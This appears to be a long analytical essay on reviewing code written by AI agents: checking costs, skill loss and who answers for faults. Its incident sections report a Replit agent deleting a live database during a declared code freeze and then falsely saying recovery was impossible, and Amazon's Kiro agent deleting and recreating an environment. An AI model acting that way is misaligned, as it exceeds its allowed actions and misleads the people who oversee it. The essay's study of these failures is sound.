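Lijo models checking as a search. Suppose a defect takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but costs 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking then pays only if the chance of a defect is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, someone who knows the agent's true error rate should check for:

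checking time = 5 minutes × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

The best checking time is about 12 minutes if the agent makes an error in 10% of tasks, but less than a minute if it does so in 1%. In both cases, a defect gets through in about 0.85% of tasks. In this model, a more reliable agent saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%.

Someone who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is will check too little. If the true error rate is 10%, they save about 12 minutes of checking per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra defects are counted. Underestimating the agent by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. These estimates come from a model that assumes at most one important defect per task and no false alarms, so the exact figures won't carry over to real code review.

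Lijo tested the effect of over-trust in October 2026, using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to review short financial briefs rather than people to review code. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and some had one deliberate error. The model could look up any figure in the companies' official filings. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 600 minutes per missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

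In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it checked thoroughly and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. In 29 of 40 reviews, it looked up nothing. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes a brief and caused 135 minutes of harm.

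The reviewer's choice made sense given the 3% error rate it had been told. At that rate, a full check takes 27 minutes and prevents an average of only 18 minutes of harm. At the true rate of 30%, it would have prevented an average of 180 minutes. A software team could make the same mistake by applying the cost rule with a defect rate from a vendor's benchmark.

Warning the reviewer hardly helped. When Lijo told it to treat claims about past reliability as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information about a change restored the reviewers' ability to find problems, but warning them about it did not.

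The experiment used one reviewer model with its costs written into its instructions, so it can't show how people would behave. Lijo also reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, in an average of 37.7 minutes. Of those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it, 60% got it right, in an average of 26.2 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, but they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences.

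### Earning the right to skip review

A team can estimate the defect rate for one kind of change by auditing a random sample of those changes. Suppose it audits 300 and finds no defects. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean changes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, the number of clean audits it needs for that confidence is about 3 divided by the rate it wants to rule out.

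The cost rule determines how low the rate has to be. In the table, a review is assumed to cost $50 and catch half the defects.

| Cost of a defect | Review stops paying below this defect rate | Clean audits needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20% | 14 |
| $5,000 | 2% | 149 |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A team could soon justify no longer reviewing wording changes, but it could never justify this for changes that might cost $1 million. Even if somebody had audited all 1,500 of the OpenAI team's pull requests and found nothing wrong, the team could only have claimed a defect rate below 0.2%. Migrations happen too rarely for a team to audit enough of them. A team that runs 30 a year would need ten years to collect 300 audits, so it would do better to make each migration reversible.

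Lijo's experiment includes a case in which skipping review was justified. Besides the briefs with deliberate errors, it included 140 that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote in the normal way, and all of them were correct. That puts the model's error rate below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check would become worthwhile. However, many of the briefs used the same companies' filings, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 140 independent briefs would be.

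Code changes can overlap in the same way. A team that audits 300 nearly identical updates to the same library learns little about any other kind of change. Audits also have to be more thorough than ordinary reviews. If auditors find only half of the defects, 300 clean audits support a claim that the defect rate is below 2%, not 1%. If auditors find one defect among the 300 changes, the team would need about 473 audits in total to support the 1% claim. Changes that shipped unread and drew no complaints don't count as clean audits, because nobody has looked for defects in them.

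The evidence also goes out of date. The OpenAI team used several generations of models within a few months. Lopopolo told Latent Space that after one upgrade the agent became less likely to wait for slow commands, so the team had to rebuild part of its tooling. An upgrade can reduce defects overall but introduce new kinds. After a new model, a major change to the harness or a move to a different type of task, a team should treat its old audits as weaker evidence and go back to reviewing more changes.

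The speed of auditing therefore matters. A team that merges 100 changes of one kind each month can collect 300 audits in three months if it audits every change. If it audits one in ten, it will need two and a half years, and by then it will almost certainly be using a different model.

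## Understanding code that no person wrote

An audit can show that unread code works today, but somebody will eventually have to change it. Suppose the app that sells credits now matches each payment to a permanent user ID. A year later, an engineer asks an agent to simplify the payment code, and the agent proposes dropping the ID and using the email address that Stripe already supplies. To judge this proposal, the engineer needs to know how the code works, such as which other features rely on the ID. They also need to know that the team chose the ID because some customers pay and log in with different addresses. An engineer who knows neither needs the skill to find out by reading the code, tracing a payment or reproducing the old bug.

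### Cognitive debt and intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, distinguishes three ways software can become hard to change. Technical debt, an established term, means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is the lack of a record, in documents, specifications and tests, of the software's goals, its constraints and the reasons for its design.

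A team can have one kind of debt without the others. The code that handles credits may be tidy, but if the engineer who fixed the email bug leaves, nobody may remember why the lookup uses an ID. If that engineer wrote the reason down, a colleague can read it and the team recovers quickly. Otherwise the team also has intent debt, and reading the code won't remove it, because the code shows which identifier the team chose but not what went wrong with the other one. Storey warns that reasons can be impossible to recover later, whereas a team can clean up messy code at any time.

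Storey saw both debts in a student team on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated features. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's account, and student teams got stuck like this before AI. Storey accepts that neither debt is new, but argues that with AI both grow faster and are harder to notice, because someone who writes even bad code by hand learns something about it.

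How well a team needs to understand its code depends on its plans. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. By that definition, a team that will throw its prototype away next week has almost no cognitive debt.

### How well people know code they had an AI write

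Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people find faults more easily in code they wrote themselves. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in the participant's two methods and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant, and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

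On these figures, people who used the assistant kept about 60% of the advantage that authors have over strangers. An engineer running a fleet would probably keep less. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less than the others. The assistant also ran on a small model that always failed one of the tasks on its first attempt when the researchers tried it. This gave participants a reason to look closely that they would not have with an agent that succeeds at once.

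In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some students had an agent that edited their files, while the rest had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate games, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers conventionally call large.

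The students who used the agent were worse at recognising their code and saying what parts of it were for. They were not clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if a piece of code changed, which is the closest of these tasks to maintenance work. When all the students then had to add features with only the chatbot, those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete game. Among students whose first versions worked equally well, those who had used the agent did worse, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the agent had helped make their first versions work.

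### Whether people still learn the skill

Working out an unfamiliar system is a different skill from understanding a particular one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on that skill, run as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The experiment recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic describes most of them as junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks that required the library. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

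The group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper reports the gap as 17%.) If the assistant made no difference to learning, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The AI group finished around two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

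The average conceals large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways.

| How the developer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
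| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven developers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. But these groups are small, and the developers chose their own approach, so the people most interested in learning may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

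Studies outside the workplace suggest the same thing but have a similar weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for competitions. Those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among users who had reached elite contests. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though they may have been struggling already. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet shown AI eroding skills at scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups, and the usage data that covers millions of people doesn't record what they learn.

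### Whether the next developer pays for it

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI assistance is harder for another developer to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and were asked to extend it without AI.

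Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to change it, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. Neither this difference (p = 0.56) nor the difference in the quality of the code they produced was statistically significant. The second phase had fewer than the 128 developers that Borg and colleagues had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could still take about a fifth longer to change. Many of the times were also the developers' own estimates, because about half of all participants had taken breaks or spread the work over several sittings.

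This result is compatible with the experiments on comprehension, because it compares two groups of developers who had not written the code they inherited. The comparison therefore tested the code and could not detect what the original developers had failed to learn. It provides evidence about technical debt, but little about cognitive debt. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when hardly any of its participants used an agent to write a whole feature. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu later studied open-source projects that had adopted coding agents and found that the code did become harder to follow. Borg works for CodeScene, whose quality measure the experiment used.

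A survey published in October 2026 suggests that AI-generated code is already causing problems for companies, though the vendor that commissioned it has a stake in the results. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the figures. The 300 respondents were senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. In the previous six months, 81% had experienced an incident or outage that they linked to AI coding tools.

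The comparison of hours doesn't show that debugging time has increased. If an agent halves the time an engineer spends writing code, debugging can take up more of the week than writing even if there are no more bugs than before. Showing an increase would require a figure from before the company used AI. Leaders are also poorly placed to know how well their engineers understand each change, so the 35% is best read as a sign that many leaders are worried.

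### How far the comparison with compilers holds

Karpathy argues that people can outsource their thinking but not their understanding. In the email bug, for example, an agent can do all the reasoning needed to write the lookup, but somebody has to realise that an email address doesn't identify a customer, or they won't know what to ask for or when to object. That knowledge is about customers and payments, and an engineer can have it without reading the code. Karpathy's claim is therefore a stronger argument for understanding what the software must do than for understanding every line.

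Engineers have long depended on code they never read. They use compilers that few of them understand and libraries written by strangers. Storey concedes this and adds that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system. Some practitioners conclude that teams can also rely on an agent's code without reading it.

Willison compares his agents' code with an image-resizing service. The comparison works well for a self-contained part with a stable interface, meaning a fixed set of inputs and outputs that the rest of the software relies on. A team can test the resizing service, for example, on thousands of pictures and replace it without changing anything else.

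Much of the code agents write is different. The rules for credits, for example, involve accounts, payments, refunds and emails, and they change whenever the business changes. Other code comes to depend on details that nobody promised to keep the same.

An agent's behaviour is also harder to predict than a compiler's. A programming language defines what each statement means, so an engineer who knows the language can tell what the compiled program should do. A request in English leaves many choices open, and the agent makes them. For example, an agent asked twice to sort customers by surname might order two people called Young differently the second time.

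Another advantage of popular compilers and libraries is that other people look after them. Thousands of teams use the same version and report its faults, and the maintainers know how it works. The credits feature runs in only one app, so if its own team doesn't understand it, there may be nobody else to ask.

Teams also tend to treat an agent's output differently from a compiler's. An engineer who compiles a program keeps the source code and makes the next change there, but a team using an agent usually keeps the generated code and discards the conversation that explained what it was for. A team comes closer to using an agent as a compiler if it keeps a precise specification and strong tests, and changes those first.

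### Keeping and rebuilding understanding

The easiest remedy for intent debt is to write decisions down when the team makes them. An architectural decision record is a short note on what the team chose, why, and which alternatives it rejected. For the credits feature, two sentences about mismatched email addresses would be enough for an engineer or agent to reject the proposed simplification. Some practitioners think such records aren't worth the effort because a team can reconstruct what it needs later. Storey supports them with experience and argument, but no experiment that measures how much they help.

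Records are of little use if people can't find the one they need. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that leads a reader from a user's need to the design decision, the code, the tests and any open questions. AI suggests stops for the tour and flags those that may be out of date, while people decide what to include and write the narrative.

Asking the agent to explain its code can help, but only if the engineer uses the answer. The two developers who scored 86% on the Trio quiz had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students with the agent could also read summaries and review every edit, yet they understood less. Those who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. Storey warns against letting AI produce all the documentation, because the team then appears to understand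 software that nobody has thought about.

Simpler code may also help, since Balepur and colleagues found that students understood more when the agent had written simple code. People can also learn from checking the agent's work. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Qiao and colleagues of 15 people working on an existing codebase, in which those who verified the assistant's output often understood the code much better.

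Storey also recommends regular walkthroughs, in which developers explain code they didn't write. Knowing they will have to explain the code gives developers a reason to pay attention to it beforehand. In memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues describe, people who let a device remember things for them did worse on a surprise test, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming. But a warning may not be enough under time pressure. The developers in the Trio experiment knew about the quiz and still learned less with AI, though they had also been told to work as fast as they could.

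A team can check its understanding by having an engineer predict what a small change will do and then making the change in a test copy. If the result surprises the engineer, which Storey treats as a reliable sign of cognitive debt, the team can trace the reason together, or have an agent rebuild the feature with a different design and compare the two versions. Code review also spreads knowledge, but it was the first practice to break down at the company He and colleagues studied.

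All of this takes time that agents were supposed to save, so a team has to choose where to spend it. The team should walk through the payment code long before the image resizer. In a focus group that Oertel and colleagues cite, 22 participants saw cognitive debt as the organisational risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system one doesn't fully understand.

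## Who answers for code that an agent wrote

Suppose the email bug reaches customers. An agent wrote the faulty lookup from a ticket that didn't mention people who pay from a different address. Ivan, the engineer who relies on specifications and test results, directed the agent. A colleague approved the change without comment, and their manager had told the team to double its output. Asking who is responsible could mean who caused the bug, who is to blame, who is accountable, or who is the author of the code.

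All of them helped to cause the fault, including the agent. Something can cause a fault without understanding anything, as a power cut can. A person is to blame only if they fell short of what others could fairly expect of them. Ivan might be to blame if he knew that customers use several addresses and never tested that case.

Accountability is the duty, within an organisation or profession, to explain a result and bear its consequences. Ivan can be accountable without being to blame. Even if he had checked everything a careful engineer would check, he would still have to explain the missing credits and get them restored. An agent can't take over this duty, because it loses nothing if its explanation is false.

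Projects such as LLVM treat the human contributor as the author of agent-written code, even though the agent produced the text, so that reviewers have somebody to ask. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, and 14.6% gave it for a human-written one.

### Control and knowledge at 40 changes a day

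Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are responsible for an action only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies both conditions to machines. A responsible person knows the particular facts of the situation and can choose freely among suitable alternatives.

An engineer who has six hours a day to approve 40 agent changes has nine minutes for each. If a proper review takes half an hour, the engineer can review 12 and has to approve the other 28 after a glance at the test results.

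The engineer doesn't know the particular facts about those 28 changes, and if one contains the email lookup, they have probably never seen it. But they do know something about the whole batch. If 2% of changes are faulty, the chance that a day's 40 include at least one faulty change is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. It may be unfair to blame the engineer for missing one particular line, yet fair to blame them for approving changes at this rate month after month. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge as an answer to the question of responsibility, because a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a machine will work in a given case. That is a reason not to blame the engineer for the single error, but it doesn't excuse the decision to keep approving changes at this rate.

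Control depends on what happens when the engineer rejects a change. An engineer who chose to run eight agents can stop four of them. If a manager requires 40 agents and treats each rejected change as a failure to deliver, the engineer can still reject changes but has little control, and the manager has more.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for what some machines do. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division doesn't work for a machine that learns while it operates, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. This leaves a responsibility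 gap, in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the machine's action.

One of Matthias's examples, genetic programming, is close to a coding agent. Simulated evolution produces the program, so code that no person wrote comes between the programmer and the product. Matthias thinks the programmer then loses even the small amount of control that remains with other learning systems.

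However, an engineer can read the code an agent submits before anybody runs it, whereas they can't read a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers. So somebody can have both knowledge of reviewed code and control over it. Commands that an agent runs by itself are closer to the cases Matthias had in mind, because nobody sees them until they have taken effect.

Matthias also says that human supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, as it is for the engineer with 40 changes. But this limit is partly the company's choice, because it could merge 12 changes a day or pay for more reviewers. If it does neither, the people who chose the pace had control over it and could have known the risk, so the responsibility gap is smaller than it seems to the engineer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that using autonomous systems doesn't necessarily create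 such a gap.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility for an accident is unclear, people may assign it to whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

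Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident and had directed workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

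The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which they never recovered. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be at fault under those rules.

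A permission prompt can divide responsibility in the same way, because once the user approves a command, the software has worked as designed. But most people in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company that relies on prompts can predict that its users will too.

Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that automation made flying more dangerous. She also doesn't think every accident produces a crumple zone. She expects them mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s didn't produce one. The radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, but by the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software.

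In *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, Melo (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. A developer who can't realistically inspect an agent's many steps may have to answer for results they had no meaningful way to prevent.

### What meaningful human control requires

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out the conditions for people to keep both control and responsibility. They developed the account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to change what happens.

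They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. An agent that keeps changing code after its user tells it to stop fails this condition. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

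The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen if an agent's maker knows how often its safety checks fail, while the engineer who answers for the result believes they almost never do.

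Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, if an engineer is too tired to judge the 35th change of the day, the responsibility goes back to whoever decided that morning how many agents to run, or to whoever set the quota. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, and isn't only a way to find somebody to blame afterwards.

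### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a Replit agent. He wrote on SaaStr that he had spent more than 100 hours vibe coding over nine days. The agent then deleted the production database, which held live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters.

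Lemkin had authority over the app, but Replit had decided what the agent could access. Development and the live app shared a single database, and the agent could write to it. Lemkin accepts some of the fault because it never occurred to him that they might share one. He told the agent to stop, but nothing in the platform enforced his instructions.

The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it anyway, and told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer. The Stack was less sympathetic, noting that Replit's introductory documentation described how to roll back a project.

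The agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part" drew much of the attention, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent had just given false information about recovery, and its statement that it panicked doesn't explain why it could write to live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". He did not dispute it or blame the customer. According to NDTV, he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

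Replit now bars the agent from modifying the production database. When a user publishes a new version, the platform flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend a similar solution for self-driving cars, which is to give them separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. Replit's approval step also makes responsibility clearer, since a user who ignores a specific warning about lost data had both knowledge and control. Lemkin still doubted that Replit's changes would make a true code freeze possible.

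### Amazon's outages

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a 13-hour interruption occurred in mid-December 2025 after engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

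Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It confirmed one event, which affected a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had asked about it. It said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. The Decoder adds that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common.

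The two accounts agree that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the agent used them. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off before it could push changes, but that it had the permissions of its operator. Either narrower permissions or a different decision by the agent would have prevented the outage, so both the permissions and the decision were causes.

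"User error" is therefore a judgement about blame. Amazon has a point, because the same permissions would have let a person or an ordinary script do the same damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon had blamed a bug in automation software for an earlier outage. But the phrase also protects the reputation of Amazon's own product and directs attention to one engineer instead of to whoever decided that an agent should inherit its operator's permissions. The claims against the tool came from unnamed employees, so neither side's account is independent.

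Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. The company attributed the outage to an erroneous software deployment, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of a Financial Times report. Fortune (2026) reports four serious incidents in one week.

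Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, says someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The note doesn't establish that AI caused the six-hour outage, or how many of the incidents involved AI.

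According to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon called the meeting "part of normal business". On 11 March it published a correction of the Financial Times, its second in three weeks according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026).

### Whether sign-off adds safety

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that this rule adds work to a team that layoffs have reduced. The extra work could be large. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer was opening about two pull requests per working day by April 2026. At that rate, a senior engineer who signed off for eight developers would have about 16 to review each day, which would take eight hours at half an hour each.

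If senior engineers don't have that time, critics can argue that sign-off shifts the blame without making the software safer. For example, the engineer with 40 changes a day gets an average of 0.8 faulty ones if 2% are faulty. Suppose a half-hour review catches half of the faults and a quick glance catches one in 20. An engineer who glances at everything stops 0.04 faults a day and lets the other 0.76 reach customers under the engineer's name.

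Supporters can reply that a named owner has a reason to refuse or slow the work. Suppose this engineer reviews 12 changes properly and refuses to sign the other 28 until there is time to review them. The number of faults that get through falls by 84%, to 0.12 a day. Most of the improvement comes from releasing fewer changes rather than from better reviewing, but it depends on the engineer being willing to refuse.

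Whether the owner will actually refuse depends on what it costs them. A purely self-interested owner refuses an unread change when:

chance of a fault × personal cost of the blame > personal cost of refusing

If 2% of changes are faulty, refusing to sign is in an engineer's interest only if the blame for a fault would be more than 50 times as bad for them as the trouble caused by one refusal. A manager who complains about every delay can easily make signing the better choice for the engineer, particularly if the person who signed isn't blamed for most faults. Professional pride may lead an engineer to refuse anyway, but a company that depends on this is asking its most careful people to put up with the trouble its output target causes.

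There is little direct evidence on how named owners behave when agents write the code. The surge in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggests that asking for a person's approval doesn't by itself make them slow down. However, the study didn't measure what reviewers risked by approving.

The reply is therefore right about some organisations. Sign-off can add safety if the owner has time to check, can see the evidence, and can refuse without a penalty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should establish in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must make this possible. An engineer offered a sign-off role could ask how many changes a day it involves and what happened to the last person who rejected one. If the queue grows, the person who sets the target has to lower it or add reviewers. Otherwise, that person should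 share accountability for what gets through.

### Disclosure and human sign-off in open source

Open-source maintainers can't rely on a contributor's employer to assign responsibility, so some projects assign it in their contribution rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Only about 6% of the 1,000 repositories therefore required disclosure.

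Disclosing the use of an agent helps reviewers look for mistakes typical of agents, but it doesn't establish that anybody will answer for the code. A rule on human involvement can establish that someone will, without revealing which tool the contributor used. Rahman and colleagues also cite research by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in review. Projects that adopt a policy may already be better run, so the policy may not be the cause.

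The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses both kinds of rule. Its contributors have long added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Under the kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants, agents must not add this line, because only a person can certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

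Maintainers who pass a change along add their own sign-off, and a reviewer can add a "Reviewed-by" line. The record shows who submitted the code, who handled it, who reviewed it, and whether an agent helped. A contributor can still leave out the agent or sign off without reading the code, but a maintainer who discovers this knows whom to ask and can stop accepting that person's changes.

### What an audit trail has to record

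An audit trail is a record that lets somebody later reconstruct what happened and who allowed it. Melo proposes that teams record what an agent suggested, why, on what evidence, and who approved it. A team could then measure the share of its AI-assisted changes that have such a record. Melo offers this as a proposal for research and doesn't test whether it improves software.

For the credits feature, the trail would include the ticket, the agent's instructions, the model and harness versions, the commands the agent ran, the test results and the approval. The agent should also have its own account. If it acts under the engineer's, the log may show only that the engineer deleted a database, and an investigator could blame the engineer for a command the engineer never saw.

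The trail should rely more on recorded commands than on the agent's explanations. Lemkin's agent misinformed him about whether he could recover his data, while a log of its commands would have shown what it deleted. Lemkin recommends that companies log every action an agent takes and allow access to production only with explicit, temporary authorisation.

A log that records only the last approval can make a moral crumple zone worse, because it names one engineer and omits the decisions that left them nine minutes to review each change. To show who had control, the log also has to record who granted the agent's permissions, who set the output target, and whether anybody had warned that reviewers couldn't keep up. Even then, it can't prove that the person who approved a change understood it.

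### Whether one person can direct both the author and the reviewer

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. In accounting, someone other than the requester approves a payment, and in software, someone other than the author approves a change. This makes deliberate harm harder, because a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice and an intruder would need to take over two accounts. It also means that a second person looks at the change and may not share the author's assumptions.

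Suppose Ivan has one agent write the credits feature and another review it. If the rule only requires the author and the reviewer to have different accounts, he complies. But he controls both agents, so he could tell the reviewer to ignore the payment code, or switch to a reviewer that objects less. He could weaken the check without being dishonest, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did when it made its reviewing agents more lenient to keep work moving.

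Ivan's mistakes can also reach both agents through his instructions. Even if the reviewing agent runs on a different model and detects a mistake, it has no duty to object and faces no consequences for failing to. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Alami and colleagues, based on 16 interviews and a set of focus groups. It found that review between colleagues turns individual responsibility into shared responsibility, and that using a language model as the reviewer disrupts this mutual accountability.

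| Arrangement | Can one person ship a harmful change alone? | Does a second person check the author's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan directs an agent and approves its work | Yes | No |
| Ivan directs both the writing agent and the reviewing agent | Yes | No |
| Ivan directs the writing agent, and another team controls the reviewing agent | Sometimes, if he can get the change past it | Partly, through the instructions the other team wrote |
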